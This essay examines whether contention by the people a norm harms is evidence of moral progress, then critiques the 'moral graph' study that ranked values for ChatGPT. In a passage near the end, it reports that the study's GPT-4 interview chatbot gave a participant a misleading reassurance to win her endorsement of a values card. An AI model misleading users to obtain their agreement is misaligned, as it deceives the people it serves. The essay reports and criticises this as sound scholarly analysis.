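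One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, a poor and mostly Black city that changed its water supply in 2014. Residents complained of rashes and brown, foul-smelling water, but officials assured them for more than a year that the water was safe. Deferring to the residents would have meant believing them, which the officials did not do, but the residents did not yet know exactly what was wrong. They worked with scientists from Virginia Tech, collecting samples from their own taps and sending them to be tested. The tests showed that the water contained lead, which nobody can see or taste.

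## The contention condition, premise by premise

Laboratory tests could settle whether the residents or the officials in Flint were right about the water, but they can't test a norm. A society that has changed a norm therefore needs some other reason to think the change was for the better. Anderson thinks contention by the people the norm harmed provides one. She makes the case piecemeal, in papers and interviews over about ten years, but its steps fit together roughly as follows.

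1. People who hold power under a norm, and do not have to answer to those it harms, tend to think the norm better than it is.
2. They seldom correct this bias by reflecting alone or by arguing among themselves.
3. Contention by the people the norm harms tends to correct it, because it brings out facts the powerful have missed and makes them answer objections they could otherwise ignore.
4. When a method corrects a bias, judgements that people reach with it deserve more confidence than judgements they reach without it.
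5. So if the people a norm harmed contended against it, and their society changed its mind as a result, we have more reason to think the change was progress than if it had changed its mind without them.

Premise 4 is the lesson of the double-blind drug trial and is hard to dispute. The first three premises are about psychology and history, and are true only for the most part. Concluding that there is no progress without protest requires replacing "seldom" in premise 2 with "never". That stronger premise is doubtful, because the Florida canvassers changed voters' minds with a conversation on the doorstep.

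Wark (2024), in *Echo Chambers and Moral Progress*, defends something close to premise 2 for moral reasoning in general. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. They also tend to look only for reasons that support their own side, and to stop once they have a few that seem good enough. Wark accepts much of this but agrees with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that people reason better against an opponent, who will catch bad arguments they would have let pass. A friend who agrees with them probably won't, because he tends to miss the same things. Arguing with an opponent helps only if they take the opponent seriously. A climate scientist has little to learn from someone who denies climate change and knows none of the science, and the denier will learn from her only if he thinks she is worth listening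 to.

This supports the need for real opponents, but those opponents don't have to be the people the norm harms. Fuller had a determined opponent in Wayland, who had never been a slave. Premise 3 therefore needs one of two further claims, both of which Anderson believes. The first is that the people harmed know things other opponents don't. The second is that their refusal counts as evidence in a way that a bystander's disagreement does not.

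### Three versions of the condition

The contention condition says that a change in values can be judged progress only, or more confidently, if the people harmed by the old norm contended for it. That wording leaves room for claims of very different strength:

- Strong version: without contention by the harmed, there is no progress.
- Middle version: there may be progress without it, but nobody is justified in judging that there is.
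- Weak version: contention by the harmed justifies more confidence that a change is progress.

Anderson's strongest statements are about what causes societies to give up unjust norms. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics, in a discussion of the civil rights movement, that only disruptive action by masses of people "really forces change". In her 2015 paper on moral bias, she wrote that the oppressed must take an active part in contention themselves. But a person could accept both claims and still allow that a norm might improve by accident.

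Anderson is much more careful about evidence. In the same interview, she spoke only of "greater confidence" in conclusions that people reach after correcting for bias. In the abstract of her 2014 lecture on free labor, she wrote that biases are "more likely to be corrected" when everyone affected takes part. In 2023, she claimed only a "reason to believe" that a change is progress.

She comes closest to the middle version in a passage Wark quotes, where she requires that all sides to a moral dispute be able to take part as equals, in ways the others can't dismiss. Hardly anyone could justify a moral judgement if every justified one had to meet that requirement. The requirement makes more sense as a description of moral inquiry at its best. Her argument supports only the weak version.

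Her claim about causes could even undermine the weak version. If no norm, good or bad, ever changed without contention by the people it harmed, contention behind a particular change would be no evidence of whether the change was good. The weak version therefore holds only if bad changes happen fairly often without such contention. That is plausible, since powerful people who want a norm that suits them better can usually impose it without protesting.

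### Contention as evidence

Some invented numbers show how the weak version works. Suppose that out of 200 changes in values, 100 were improvements and 100 were not, so that before learning anything else we would give any one of them a 50% chance of being progress. Suppose also that the people harmed by the old norm contended for 60 of the improvements but only 20 of the other changes. If we then learn that a change had such contention behind it, we know it is one of 80, of which 60 were improvements, and the probability of progress is 75%. In the usual notation, this is

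(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Now suppose that contention by any group counts, including groups that want to keep power over others. Such contention might accompany 60 of the improvements and 50 of the other changes.

| What we learn about the change | Improvements | Other changes | Probability of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people harmed contended for it | 60 | 20 | 75% |
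| They did not | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Some group contended for it | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| No group did | 40 | 50 | 44% |

The strength of contention as evidence depends on how much more often it accompanies improvements than other changes. In the first case it does so three times as often, and in the second only 1.2 times as often. Knowing that people marched is therefore almost useless unless we also know who they were.

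The starting probability matters too. If we had good reason to give a change only a 10% chance of being progress, contention by the harmed would raise that chance to 25%, and we should still expect the change to be a mistake.

Nobody has counted the real frequencies, and to count them someone would have to judge the outcomes of past changes to decide which were improvements. Doctors face a similar problem with a new test for a disease. They first try it on patients whose diagnosis they know from a biopsy, then use it on patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Slavery could serve as one of the known cases. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) discusses the theory of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who proposes to learn what good moral inquiry looks like from clear cases like this, namely the abolitionist, feminist and LGBT movements.

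But all of Kitcher's cases are social movements, which involve protest almost by definition, so a sample of them would overstate how often moral progress involves protest. A fair sample would also include improvements that happened without protest, and protests by harmed people that led to something worse.

### Jaeggi's attempt to do without outcomes

A process criterion that needed no judgements of outcome would avoid this problem. Rahel Jaeggi proposes one in *Progress and Regression* (English edition 2025). She defines progress as "a self-enriching experiential learning process" through which a society solves its problems. A society regresses when it shuts itself off from experience and stops learning. With same-sex marriage, for example, she describes people coming to see that marriage serves purposes other than having children, and letting go of rigid ideas about husbands and wives.

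Jaeggi wants to talk about progress without ranking every society on one scale, because Europeans used such rankings to justify colonial rule. If progress is a way of changing rather than a destination, different societies can make progress in different directions.

Sauer replies that learning of this kind is neither enough for progress nor required for it. When Nazi officials met at Wannsee, near Berlin, in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, they were drawing on experience to solve what they considered a problem. And Sauer thinks that legalizing gay marriage makes things better because it lets people marry who had been excluded for no good reason, whether or not anyone has become better at solving problems.

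Jaeggi can answer that real learning also corrects people's biases and self-deceptions, which the men at Wannsee did not do. In a reply published alongside Sauer's, Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that this answer relies on outcomes again. Supporters of Donald Trump and of the German party AfD say that mass immigration was an experiment, that it failed, and that they have learned from it. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong. But he calls this a failure to learn because he thinks they are mistaken about the facts of immigration and about what is right, and he could not have identified the failure from the form of their learning.

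The contention condition does better than Jaeggi's definition on Wannsee, because the people whose lives were at stake had no part in the process and no way to object. It also makes a more modest claim. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result:

- When one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the procedure guarantees equal slices, and everyone knew beforehand that equal slices were what they wanted.
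- A criminal trial aims at something independent of it, the conviction of the guilty, but sometimes gets it wrong.
- In a series of fair bets, no independent standard says who should end up with the money, so whatever distribution results is fair.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* applies the same distinction to progress. On Jaeggi's definition, progress is like the fair bets, since a change counts as progress because of how it came about. For Anderson, contention is more like a trial. A fair trial gives us a reason to trust the verdict that we wouldn't have if a mob had reached it, but it doesn't make the defendant guilty. Sauer's examples show that a learning process doesn't guarantee progress, but Anderson never claimed that it does.

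Fuerstein's objection still applies in part to Anderson. A slaveholder who thought slaves' acceptance of slavery was irrelevant would see no need to explain their refusal. To treat that refusal as evidence, Anderson has to make the moral assumption that everyone's acceptance of a norm counts. Fuerstein thinks any workable account of progress will need one. In his own account, based on Dewey, he openly relies on equality and freedom, and measures progress by whether people become more satisfied with their society after informed reflection and sympathetic exchange with others.

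But one can assume that everyone counts without assuming that a particular norm is wrong. People who agree that everyone counts can still disagree about how easy divorce should be, and contention by unhappy wives might give them evidence they can all use. Similarly, researchers testing a drug assume that patients' health matters, but not that the drug works.

The assumption means giving up Jaeggi's hope of avoiding comparisons between societies. Fuerstein accepts that his standard will tend to favour Sweden over Pakistan on the treatment of women. Sauer is less worried by such comparisons. He observes that nobody concludes we should invade a school because adults read better than second graders, and he thinks comparisons between societies also justify very little.

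### Movements that contend for worse norms

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump complained that he had been cheated of an election, demanded that Congress not certify the result, and broke into the Capitol during the certification. This counts as contention by Anderson's definition. Wark calls it a case of moral regression, and many people who would agree have taken part in other movements that used much the same methods.

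In her interview with Simon Cushing, Anderson suggested asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power", because she sees correcting the biases of the powerful as its main function. As for power, the rioters were acting for a sitting president, although many of them had little power of their own. As for truth, judges had already rejected dozens of lawsuits over the election, which anyone could check without deciding which party deserved to govern.

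It may be better to apply the test to a movement's claims one at a time. Anderson, for example, thought members of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that began in 2009, had good reason to resent the bailouts of big banks and the political influence of the very rich. But she also thought they were in an "epistemic bubble", listening too much to people who were scamming them and not enough to anyone else.

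Wark borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between bubbles of this kind and echo chambers. People in a bubble haven't heard the other side, and telling them about it may be enough. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so every outside objection confirms what they were told to expect. Wark argues that Gab, the social media site where much of the planning for 6 January took place, was an echo chamber, and expects argument to have little effect on its users.

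This suggests also asking whether a movement has answered its opponents' objections or only explained why such people would raise them. Someone can often find out without taking a side in the moral dispute, but the answer is only a rough guide. Wark imagines Holocaust historians who dismiss everyone outside their profession and are nevertheless right. Douglass might have looked unwilling to listen when he refused to argue that slavery was wrong, but he had been hearing the arguments for slavery all his life.

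Checks like these help with the problem in the table, where contention by any group at all raised the probability of progress only to 55%. Screening out reactionary protests makes the remaining ones better evidence of progress.

### Who counts as harmed

All of this depends on identifying the harmed people. If we identify them by asking whom the norm treats unjustly, we have assumed that the norm is unjust, so their contention can't be part of the case that it is. Asking who loses by the norm isn't enough either, because that test would count slaveholders as harmed by abolition, which cost them a great deal of money and which they complained about bitterly.

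In *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, Smyth (2020) thinks that many people now share a concern for those at the bottom of society, which would have seemed strange for most of history, but that they disagree about who is at the bottom. One person might want to keep migrants out because he thinks them inferior, and another because she believes they take jobs from the poorest citizens. Smyth doubts that her belief is justified, but if it is sincere, she is appealing to the same value as people who want to let migrants in. Similarly, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick compared most taxation to enslavement, which makes taxpayers the victims.

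The best way to avoid this circularity is to describe people's positions without using moral terms. We can ask who may use force against whom, who can leave, and who has a say in changing the norm. A slave in the American South could not leave, vote, or testify in court against a white man, while the man who owned him could do all three. A defender of slavery would have accepted these facts, and many defended those laws in print.

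A lack of power doesn't show that somebody's complaint is justified. A burglar in prison can't leave, and in many countries he can't vote, but his objection to the law against burglary is poor evidence that the law is wrong. It helps to look at what people in his position contend for. Burglars seldom campaign for a general right to enter other people's houses, since that would leave their own homes unprotected. Prison strikes are usually about matters such as pay or solitary confinement, and prisoners may well know something about these that voters don't.

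Describing positions this way also doesn't guarantee that only one side lacks power. An unemployed citizen who wants fewer migrants has little influence over employers, although he, unlike the migrants, can vote on who may enter the country. Fuerstein says that when people find their society deeply hostile to their own flourishing, this is a reason to think the society unjustified, unless they are deluded. But other reasons can outweigh this one, and in a case like this there may be such reasons on both sides.

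The campaign to ban alcohol in the United States had this structure. In the winter of 1873–74, women in Ohio and other states prayed and sang in saloons until some owners closed. Many of the women had seen their husbands drink the family's wages, and they had no vote and few legal means to stop it. In June 1919, when a national ban was close, trade unionists rallied in Washington to keep beer legal. They thought the law would deprive working men of a pleasure while the rich kept well-stocked cellars.

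In the numerical example, contention by the harmed was three times as likely to accompany an improvement as a mistake. If some other powerless group contends against the change, and such contention is three times as likely when the change is a mistake, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability goes back to 50%.

At that point, trying the norm provides better evidence. The ban took effect in January 1920 and lasted almost fourteen years. By 1929 women were organising for repeal, and many argued that illegal bars and gangsters were a worse danger to their children than saloons had been. Neither the women in the Ohio saloons nor the unionists in Washington could have known this in advance.

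Somebody has to start such an experiment, usually before most people agree with it. Fuerstein's example in *Democratic Experiments* is school desegregation. The US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and the massive opposition to that ruling took many years to fade. He argues that living under a new arrangement changes how people feel about one another, which discussion often fails to do. In his view, a democratic experiment starts from lasting dissatisfaction in "some corner of society", so contention determines which norms a society tries, and people's experience of living under them helps determine which ones it keeps.

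Fuerstein also predicts that people such as white nationalists, who feel frustrated by the presence of others, would give up their views if they had accurate information and talked honestly, as equals, with the people they object to. He may be right, but the prediction is hard to test because white nationalists mostly avoid such conversations.

### Those who cannot protest

Animals and infants have never organised a protest, and people not yet born cannot. The strong version therefore implies that no change in how we treat them could be progress, and the middle version implies that nobody could be justified in thinking that any such change was progress. Anyone who thinks that laws against beating horses were an improvement, and that we have good reason to say so, should reject both versions.

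The weak version of the condition still holds. In the table, the probability of progress fell to 33% when the harmed had not contended, but only because they could have contended and did so more often when the change was good. Horses would not have contended whether or not the change was good, so their silence isn't evidence and the probability stays at 50%. When the harmed can't contend, judging the change requires other evidence.

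Silence from people who could speak is harder to interpret. In Kitcher's theory, progress comes from a conversation in which everyone affected takes part, well informed and in sympathy with the others, and the conversation begins when somebody raises a problem. But in some societies women have accepted that certain ambitions were not for them, so nobody raises the problem. Kitcher recommends that societies periodically review such restrictions even if no one has complained. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* replies that he can't justify this if the procedure is all that makes a change progress, because without a complaint the procedure has nothing to work on. Anderson can justify such reviews because she treats contention as evidence. On her view, a norm may be bad even though nobody objects, just as a house may be on fire even though the alarm is silent, so it makes sense to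 check whether the lack of objection is misleading.

Other people may make claims for those who can't speak for themselves. In the 2015 definition that Wark quotes, contention means making claims on others "on behalf of someone's interests", and that person need not be the speaker. This fits awkwardly with Anderson's insistence that the oppressed take part themselves, but the two are compatible if that requirement applies only to those who are able to take part.

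Animal Charity Evaluators compares today's animal advocates with the British abolitionists because both had to persuade people with little or no personal connection to the victims. The abolitionists' record is encouraging, but it is also a warning, because freed people had to correct their advocates' idea of freedom by leaving the plantations. How much we should trust advocates seems to depend a good deal on whether those they speak for can correct them in this way.

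We can check claims made on behalf of animals to some extent. In 1965 a British government committee advised against fine wire mesh for the floors of hens' cages and recommended a heavier kind, but when researchers later gave hens a choice, the hens preferred the fine mesh. Children can eventually speak for themselves. Adults whose parents hit them can say what it was like, although some will have absorbed the norm and insist that it did them no harm. Future people can't correct their advocates in time. One campaigner may want to close coal mines for their sake, and another may want faster economic growth to make them richer. Both can claim to speak for future people, and we learn little from their advocacy beyond the arguments they offer.

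### Values that nobody fought for

Some norms have improved without contention by the people they harmed. Sweden abolished torture in 1734 and Prussia in 1740, according to the historian Hans Joas, whose work Smyth discusses. No movement of tortured suspects had demanded this. Cesare Beccaria, the Italian writer who often gets the credit, did not publish his book until 1764, and Smyth takes it to express a change in feeling that was already under way. This is strong evidence against the claim that norms improve only when their victims disrupt them. It is compatible with the weak version, since the example above assumed that 40 of every 100 improvements happen without contention by the harmed.

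Sauer's example of the ban on thalidomide is less of a problem for Anderson. Doctors found that this sedative caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, and manufacturers began to withdraw it in 1961. Nobody had to protest, but no values changed either, since everyone already thought it was wrong to injure babies and only learned a new fact about a drug.

A value can also be right long before anyone contends for it. In an essay written around 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham examined the harms attributed to sex between men and concluded that there was no good reason to punish it. English courts could then sentence men to death for it, so the lack of public protest by gay men proves nothing about what they thought of the law. Bentham's reasoning was good evidence that the law was wrong, and he didn't need a movement to produce it. But he didn't dare publish the essay,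 which first appeared in full in 1978.

Anderson credits the eventual change in opinion to a social movement, and above all to its members' decision to come out. She points out that gay people already had relatives, neighbours and colleagues who loved or trusted them, and who now learned that someone they knew was gay. Coming out disrupted very little except the rule that gay people should keep quiet. Cushing reminded her of Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice who told one of his clerks that he didn't know any gay people. The clerk was gay and had never told him. Powell then cast the deciding vote in a 1986 case that let states keep treating gay sex as a crime. Four years later, he said he had probably made a mistake.

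## What a general-population panel can register: the moral graph

A panel might help with ignorance like Powell's, because it can show people what strangers care about without anyone having to come out to their boss. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped their moral graph would do this. They thought voting drifts towards the average opinion, and they wanted wiser values to rank highest, whoever held them, without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

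The researchers ran the study in 2023 with funding from OpenAI. Klingefjord and Edelman belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a small research group, and Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of the project.

### From a slogan to a values card

Each participant chose one of three questions that somebody might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion and asked what she should do. In another, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old boy behave when he refused to do his homework. In the third, someone asked which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The participant then told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

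People often answer such questions with a rule or a slogan. When they did, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, about a time when they had lived by it, or about someone they admired for doing so. The aim each time was to learn what the person had paid attention to when choosing.

This question was based on the study's definition of a value. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in saying that values are criteria people use to make choices and do not treat merely as means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns what the person cares about in a friendship.

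The chatbot wrote up the result as a values card, with a title, a one-sentence instruction to ChatGPT and a short list of things to attend to. Under a card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of real curiosity and for chances to guide users towards their passions. About 97% of participants ended up with a card. A card is much more precise than a word like "honesty", which one person may use to mean admitting doubt and another to mean speaking from the heart.

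Before a new card went into the graph, software checked whether an earlier participant had produced the same one. If so, the new participant saw the earlier card and said how well it fitted. Two cards counted as the same only if they directed attention to exactly the same things, and 95% of participants later said that the merged card represented them well. Even so, a new understanding of a wrong can at first look like an old one. If a woman had described Carmita Wood's experience to such a system before anyone spoke of sexual harassment, it might have shown her an earlier participant's card about difficult colleagues.

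### What "wiser" means, and who decides

The study defines one value as wiser than another for a person in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second. The wiser value may clarify what the other was really about, or balance it against other things that matter. For example, a parent who has tried to instil discipline may come to think that curiosity gives a child the same sense of achievement more reliably. A parent who moves on from curiosity to caring about a healthy family life has started to care about something else. The graph is meant to record only the first kind of change.

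Most people would struggle to compare values in these terms, so GPT-4 wrote short stories for them. Given two cards, it first identified what both values were about, then what a person might have learned by moving from one to the other. In the example Klingefjord and colleagues print, the narrator used to rely on discipline and felt exhausted. A conversation with a friend about astronomy then led the narrator to read for hours without needing discipline. Each participant read three stories and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the narrator had become wiser.

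If most readers of a story said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an early report on the same run, says the researchers also dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. At that stage, 71 arrows had enough votes to be considered, and disagreement about direction eliminated only two.

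To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages. It counts arrows, but gives more weight to an arrow from a value that has itself attracted many. Suppose that three values each have an arrow to B, two others each have an arrow to C, and B has an arrow to A. A simple count puts B first with three, then C with two and A with one. PageRank gives every value the same starting score, *s*, and in its usual setting passes 85% of each value's score along its arrow:

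B = *s* + 0.85 × 3*s* = 3.55*s*

C = *s* + 0.85 × 2*s* = 2.7*s*

A = *s* + 0.85 × 3.55*s* ≈ 4.02*s*

A now comes first, even though only one arrow points to it, because people who preferred B to something else count indirectly towards A. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following up the referrals.

The moral graph could help detect moral progress that an ordinary poll would miss. In a society partway through a change, most people might accept each of two steps as wise even though hardly any would have proposed the end point. However, each step still needs the approval of a majority of those who judge it, so PageRank can raise a value that few people thought of, but not one that most people reject when they see it.

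The judges also differ from the person in the definition, who has learned to live by the wiser value and found that it serves the purpose of the other. The definition is close to Mill's test, which relies on the judgment of people who have tried both. The participants had only read a story about a fictional person, which GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain.

If GPT-4 can write an equally convincing story in the opposite direction, then agreement with a story is poor evidence of wisdom. It could describe a parent who praised curiosity, watched her son abandon one project after another, and came to see that he needed discipline. One could test this by giving some participants the original story and others the reverse, and checking whether most people in both groups said yes. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results, and say more work is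 needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. Until then, the small number of disputed arrows might mean that participants recognised the same wisdom, or that GPT-4 was persuasive.

The researchers suggest using true accounts from the interviews of how people's values changed. This would bring the method closer to Mill's test, though true accounts would also show values changing in more than one direction.

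### What 500 Americans produced

The 500 participants were a representative sample and typically took 15 minutes. Together they produced 85 different values and 100 arrows. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for other participants. They rated the process higher on the questions about legitimacy than similar samples rated the method behind *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which people vote on one another's written statements.

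The best-known result is that 89% called their value's place in the graph fair. The researchers showed people their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. Later summaries make this result sound broader. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, say that 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair. But the question was only about one value's position among its neighbours, and many people will accept that a stranger's card improves on theirs when little depends on it. None of the participants had used a model trained on the graph, and the institute expected satisfaction to fall once graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

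An average also doesn't show who was dissatisfied. If 89% of 500 people were content, about 55 were not. A group making up 1% of the panel would have had five members, and all five could have been among those 55 with the figure still at 89%.

Republicans and Democrats often agreed on which values ChatGPT should use, including on the abortion question, without agreeing about abortion itself. A person who thinks abortion should be illegal and one who thinks it should be freely available may both want ChatGPT to help a frightened girl find an older person she trusts. An arrow in this part of the graph therefore represents a view about how to give advice, not about whether a law or custom on abortion has improved, and nobody on the panel had to give up anything to approve it.

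### The women who had faced the choice

The method's designers shared some of the hopes of standpoint theory. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), which set out the design before the trial, says in a footnote that people marginalised by various systems, such as those without health insurance, often have a more comprehensive perspective. The designers expected others to recognise this when they read the cards, just as they might recognise that a doctor with a wonderful bedside manner knew something about giving bad news.

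Klingefjord and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the abortion scenario. They used a language model to search the interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It found 60 interviews, which had produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of the 60 interviews, or about 13. The researchers then tracked this value's rank as they added more participants' judgements to the graph. It rose towards the top when they ranked values with PageRank, but fell slightly when they ranked them by direct votes.

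Informed Autonomy is the study's best evidence that a general panel can pick up what affected people know. The graph moved this value up, whereas a majority vote on values would have moved it down slightly, and nobody had told the participants that the people who wrote it had any special experience.

This is still one value in one scenario. In about 47 of the 60 interviews, people named one of 19 other values, and the study doesn't track how those moved in the ranking. It is also unclear whether experience explains the rise. A value that combines good information with freedom to choose is broad, and the definition of "wiser" favours values that take in more considerations, so it might have received arrows no matter who proposed it. A better test would compare the values of people who had faced the decision with equally common values from people who had not, and see which rose further.

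The affected group in this case was also large. If the 60 interviews came from 60 people, they made up 12% of the panel.

### How a small group fares in a panel of 500

Many norms weigh most heavily on far fewer people. A group that makes up 1% of the population will supply about five of 500 participants, if the researchers draw them at random. A group that makes up 0.2% will supply one on average, and the chance that it supplies none at all is

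0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. Matching the sample on age, sex and party does nothing to reduce this. A panel could match the country perfectly on all three and include nobody who had been in prison or used a wheelchair.

Getting onto the panel is only the first difficulty. With three stories each, 500 people make 1,500 judgements, so the 100 surviving arrows can have had at most 15 judges each on average. The true average must be lower if some judgements went to arrows that did not survive. If the researchers had handed out stories at random, the chance that an arrow with 15 judges had at least one from the 1% group would have been

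1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14.

| Group's share of the population | Expected members among 500 | Chance of no members | Chance that at least one of 15 judges belongs to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60 | almost none | 85% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 37% | 3% |

So about 86 of the 100 arrows would have gone into the graph without a judgement from anyone in the 1% group. If a member did take part, the other 14 judges could easily outvote them.

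The researchers used software to pick the three stories closest in theme to each participant's own values card, rather than assigning stories at random. This could help a small group, since members whose cards reflected their situation would be more likely to see stories about it, but so would everyone else with a similar card. A disabled man who wrote about getting around without help might be shown the same stories as many able-bodied people who prize their independence, because the software had information about what participants said they valued but not about which norms affected their lives.

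The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in studies, so no children judged the parenting scenario. Participants agreed that it was wiser to ignite curiosity than to instil discipline, at least where motivation was the problem. This looks like the same broad shift in opinion that turned people against hitting children. It may well be an improvement, but the graph shows only that American adults approve of it.

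The institute also worried that its interview, which requires people to examine their motives and explain them to a chatbot, would suit some people better than others. It may be easier for people with more education or better English. If people who struggle with it produce vaguer cards or give up, the sample no longer matches the population even on the traits the researchers chose.

A larger panel would fix part of this. With 50,000 participants, the 1% group would have about 500 members, enough to fill a panel of its own. But it would still make up only about 1% of the judges on any arrow, so its members would be outvoted as often as before on whether one value is wiser than another.

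### How the interview handles a political demand

The participant whose answer on abortion scored highest for ideology began by saying that abortion was murder and that ChatGPT should tell the girl not to have one. The chatbot asked about decisions in her own life. She said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and thinking mainly about herself. Her faith had since matured, she said, and she was no longer pro-choice.

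The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only. She said that other religions were false and that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would go against her own. When the chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", she refused again. After one more reassurance she agreed, but repeated that it should apply only to fellow Christians.

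That reassurance was misleading. That autumn, the Meaning Alignment Institute described the project's aim as one model that people of every party and culture could consider wise. Her demand about what ChatGPT should tell everyone became a card about respecting each user's own beliefs, which was roughly what she had refused to endorse. The graph then linked her card to a winning value called "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

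She also seems to meet the study's test for having considered an abortion, which would make her one of the 60. If so, the people who had faced the decision did not all draw the same lesson from it, and the rise of Informed Autonomy reflects the views of only some of them.

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the interview to look for the personal concerns behind ideological statements, which they define as statements that aim to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. They think that many conflicts over values are really conflicts between slogans, and that behind a slogan there is often a personal concern that opponents can recognise. In the institute's 2023 design, if someone said they valued white supremacy, the chatbot would look for a motive such as protecting their community and ask them to endorse that instead.

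Companies and political parties will want to influence how widely used AI systems behave, and a process that only collected people's statements would favor whoever had the best slogan that week. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values, as they define them, are harder to plant, because only someone who has often acted on a value knows what a person pays attention to when acting on it. A rousing speech or pressure from friends might get people to repeat a phrase, but it won't give them memories of living by it. The researchers claim this protection only against sincere people who have picked up a slogan, and say that other measures will be needed against deliberate attackers.

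The researchers have limited evidence that the interview resists persuasion. They had a language model rate each participant's first message for ideology, and found that participants with high ratings were just as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that ideological participants didn't feel misrepresented, but it doesn't show that the interview resists persuasion. To test that, the researchers could have shown half the participants a stirring campaign video first and checked whether their cards came out differently.

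But people protesting against harm would be treated the same way. The rating prompt used three signs of ideology: political slogans, strong moral judgements about how other people live, and an aim to persuade. Douglass's speech of 5 July 1852 contains plenty of moral judgement and persuasion. The researchers used the ratings only to analyse their results and excluded nobody for a high score. In the interview, though, Douglass would have been asked to set aside what he demanded of the country and talk about what mattered to him in his own choices.

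A card from such an interview might say that ChatGPT should care for people who suffer, or protect families from separation. White abolitionists could have endorsed both. But the Black abolitionists' demand for equal rights is ideological by the study's definition, because it is a claim about political arrangements. A slaveholder could also have produced a sympathetic card, about looking after those who depend on him, and neither card would show that he owned the man whose interview produced the first.

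Consciousness-raising groups started from private troubles and moved to a claim about how institutions treated everyone in the group. The chatbot interview goes the other way, from the public claim back to something personal, with one participant at a time. Participants see other people's cards afterwards, but they cannot talk to one another or work out a shared explanation.

In its report on the trial, the institute lists among the graph's strengths that a marketing slogan, an inspiring vision or "a new social norm" is unlikely to get into it. But a society acquires new norms when its norms improve. Good norms are therefore also unlikely to get into the graph, at least while they are new and their supporters are still arguing for them.

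The interview filters out demands without asking about the speaker's position, so it treats Douglass's demand the same as a planter's objection to abolition. This loses useful information, even if most new slogans are bad or the good ones will eventually win by other means. In the invented figures given earlier, contention was good evidence of progress only when we knew who was protesting.

The institute recognized some of this danger in its 2023 design, where it warned that the chatbot might ask leading questions and give people values that served whoever ran the system.

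### Conflicts that somebody has to lose

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that some questions are about who wins and who loses power, and that no third value will satisfy both sides. The institute had earlier said more bluntly that democracy sometimes means making sure one group, perhaps the rulers, loses, because its victory would be bad for another, perhaps the masses. It advised against using the process for such questions and explained that the process filters them out at several stages. The interview screens out collective goals. Asking which value is wise discourages people from choosing what suits their group, and asking which is more comprehensive assumes that a balance exists.

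If such a conflict got through anyway, the institute expected it to appear as a cycle in the graph, with each group calling its own value the wiser one. It proposed to remove the cycle's arrows, erase the related votes and leave the question to some other method. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. For questions that the graph can't settle, they suggest voting, or separate models for different users.

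The institute particularly wanted to stop majorities from using the process against minorities, but cycles in the graph are a poor way to detect this. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But if more than half of the voters agree on a single ranking, and all of them vote on every pair, their ranking always wins and no cycle appears. The graph may therefore show a conflict between two groups of similar size, but a conflict between 99% of the population and 1% will look like a consensus.

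Suppose residents of Marathon County had judged a GPT-4 story about someone who used to talk about discrimination but learned that it was wiser to treat everybody as a neighbour and not dwell on differences. Many white residents would probably have called that a gain in wisdom. A Hmong woman who had needed a white person to vouch for her before she could rent a flat might have said it wasn't. Her answer would be one "no" among 15, too few to block the arrow or alert the researchers to a problem.

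Slavery shows that the difficulty can remain even when the affected group is large. The 1860 census counted almost four million slaves among the 31 million people in the United States. A representative sample of 500 would have included about 63 of them, slightly more than the number of interviews that mentioned abortion. On a typical arrow, about two of the 15 judges would have been slaves. In most of the country they could not have answered freely, and even if they had, the white majority would have decided whether freedom was wiser than a master's care.

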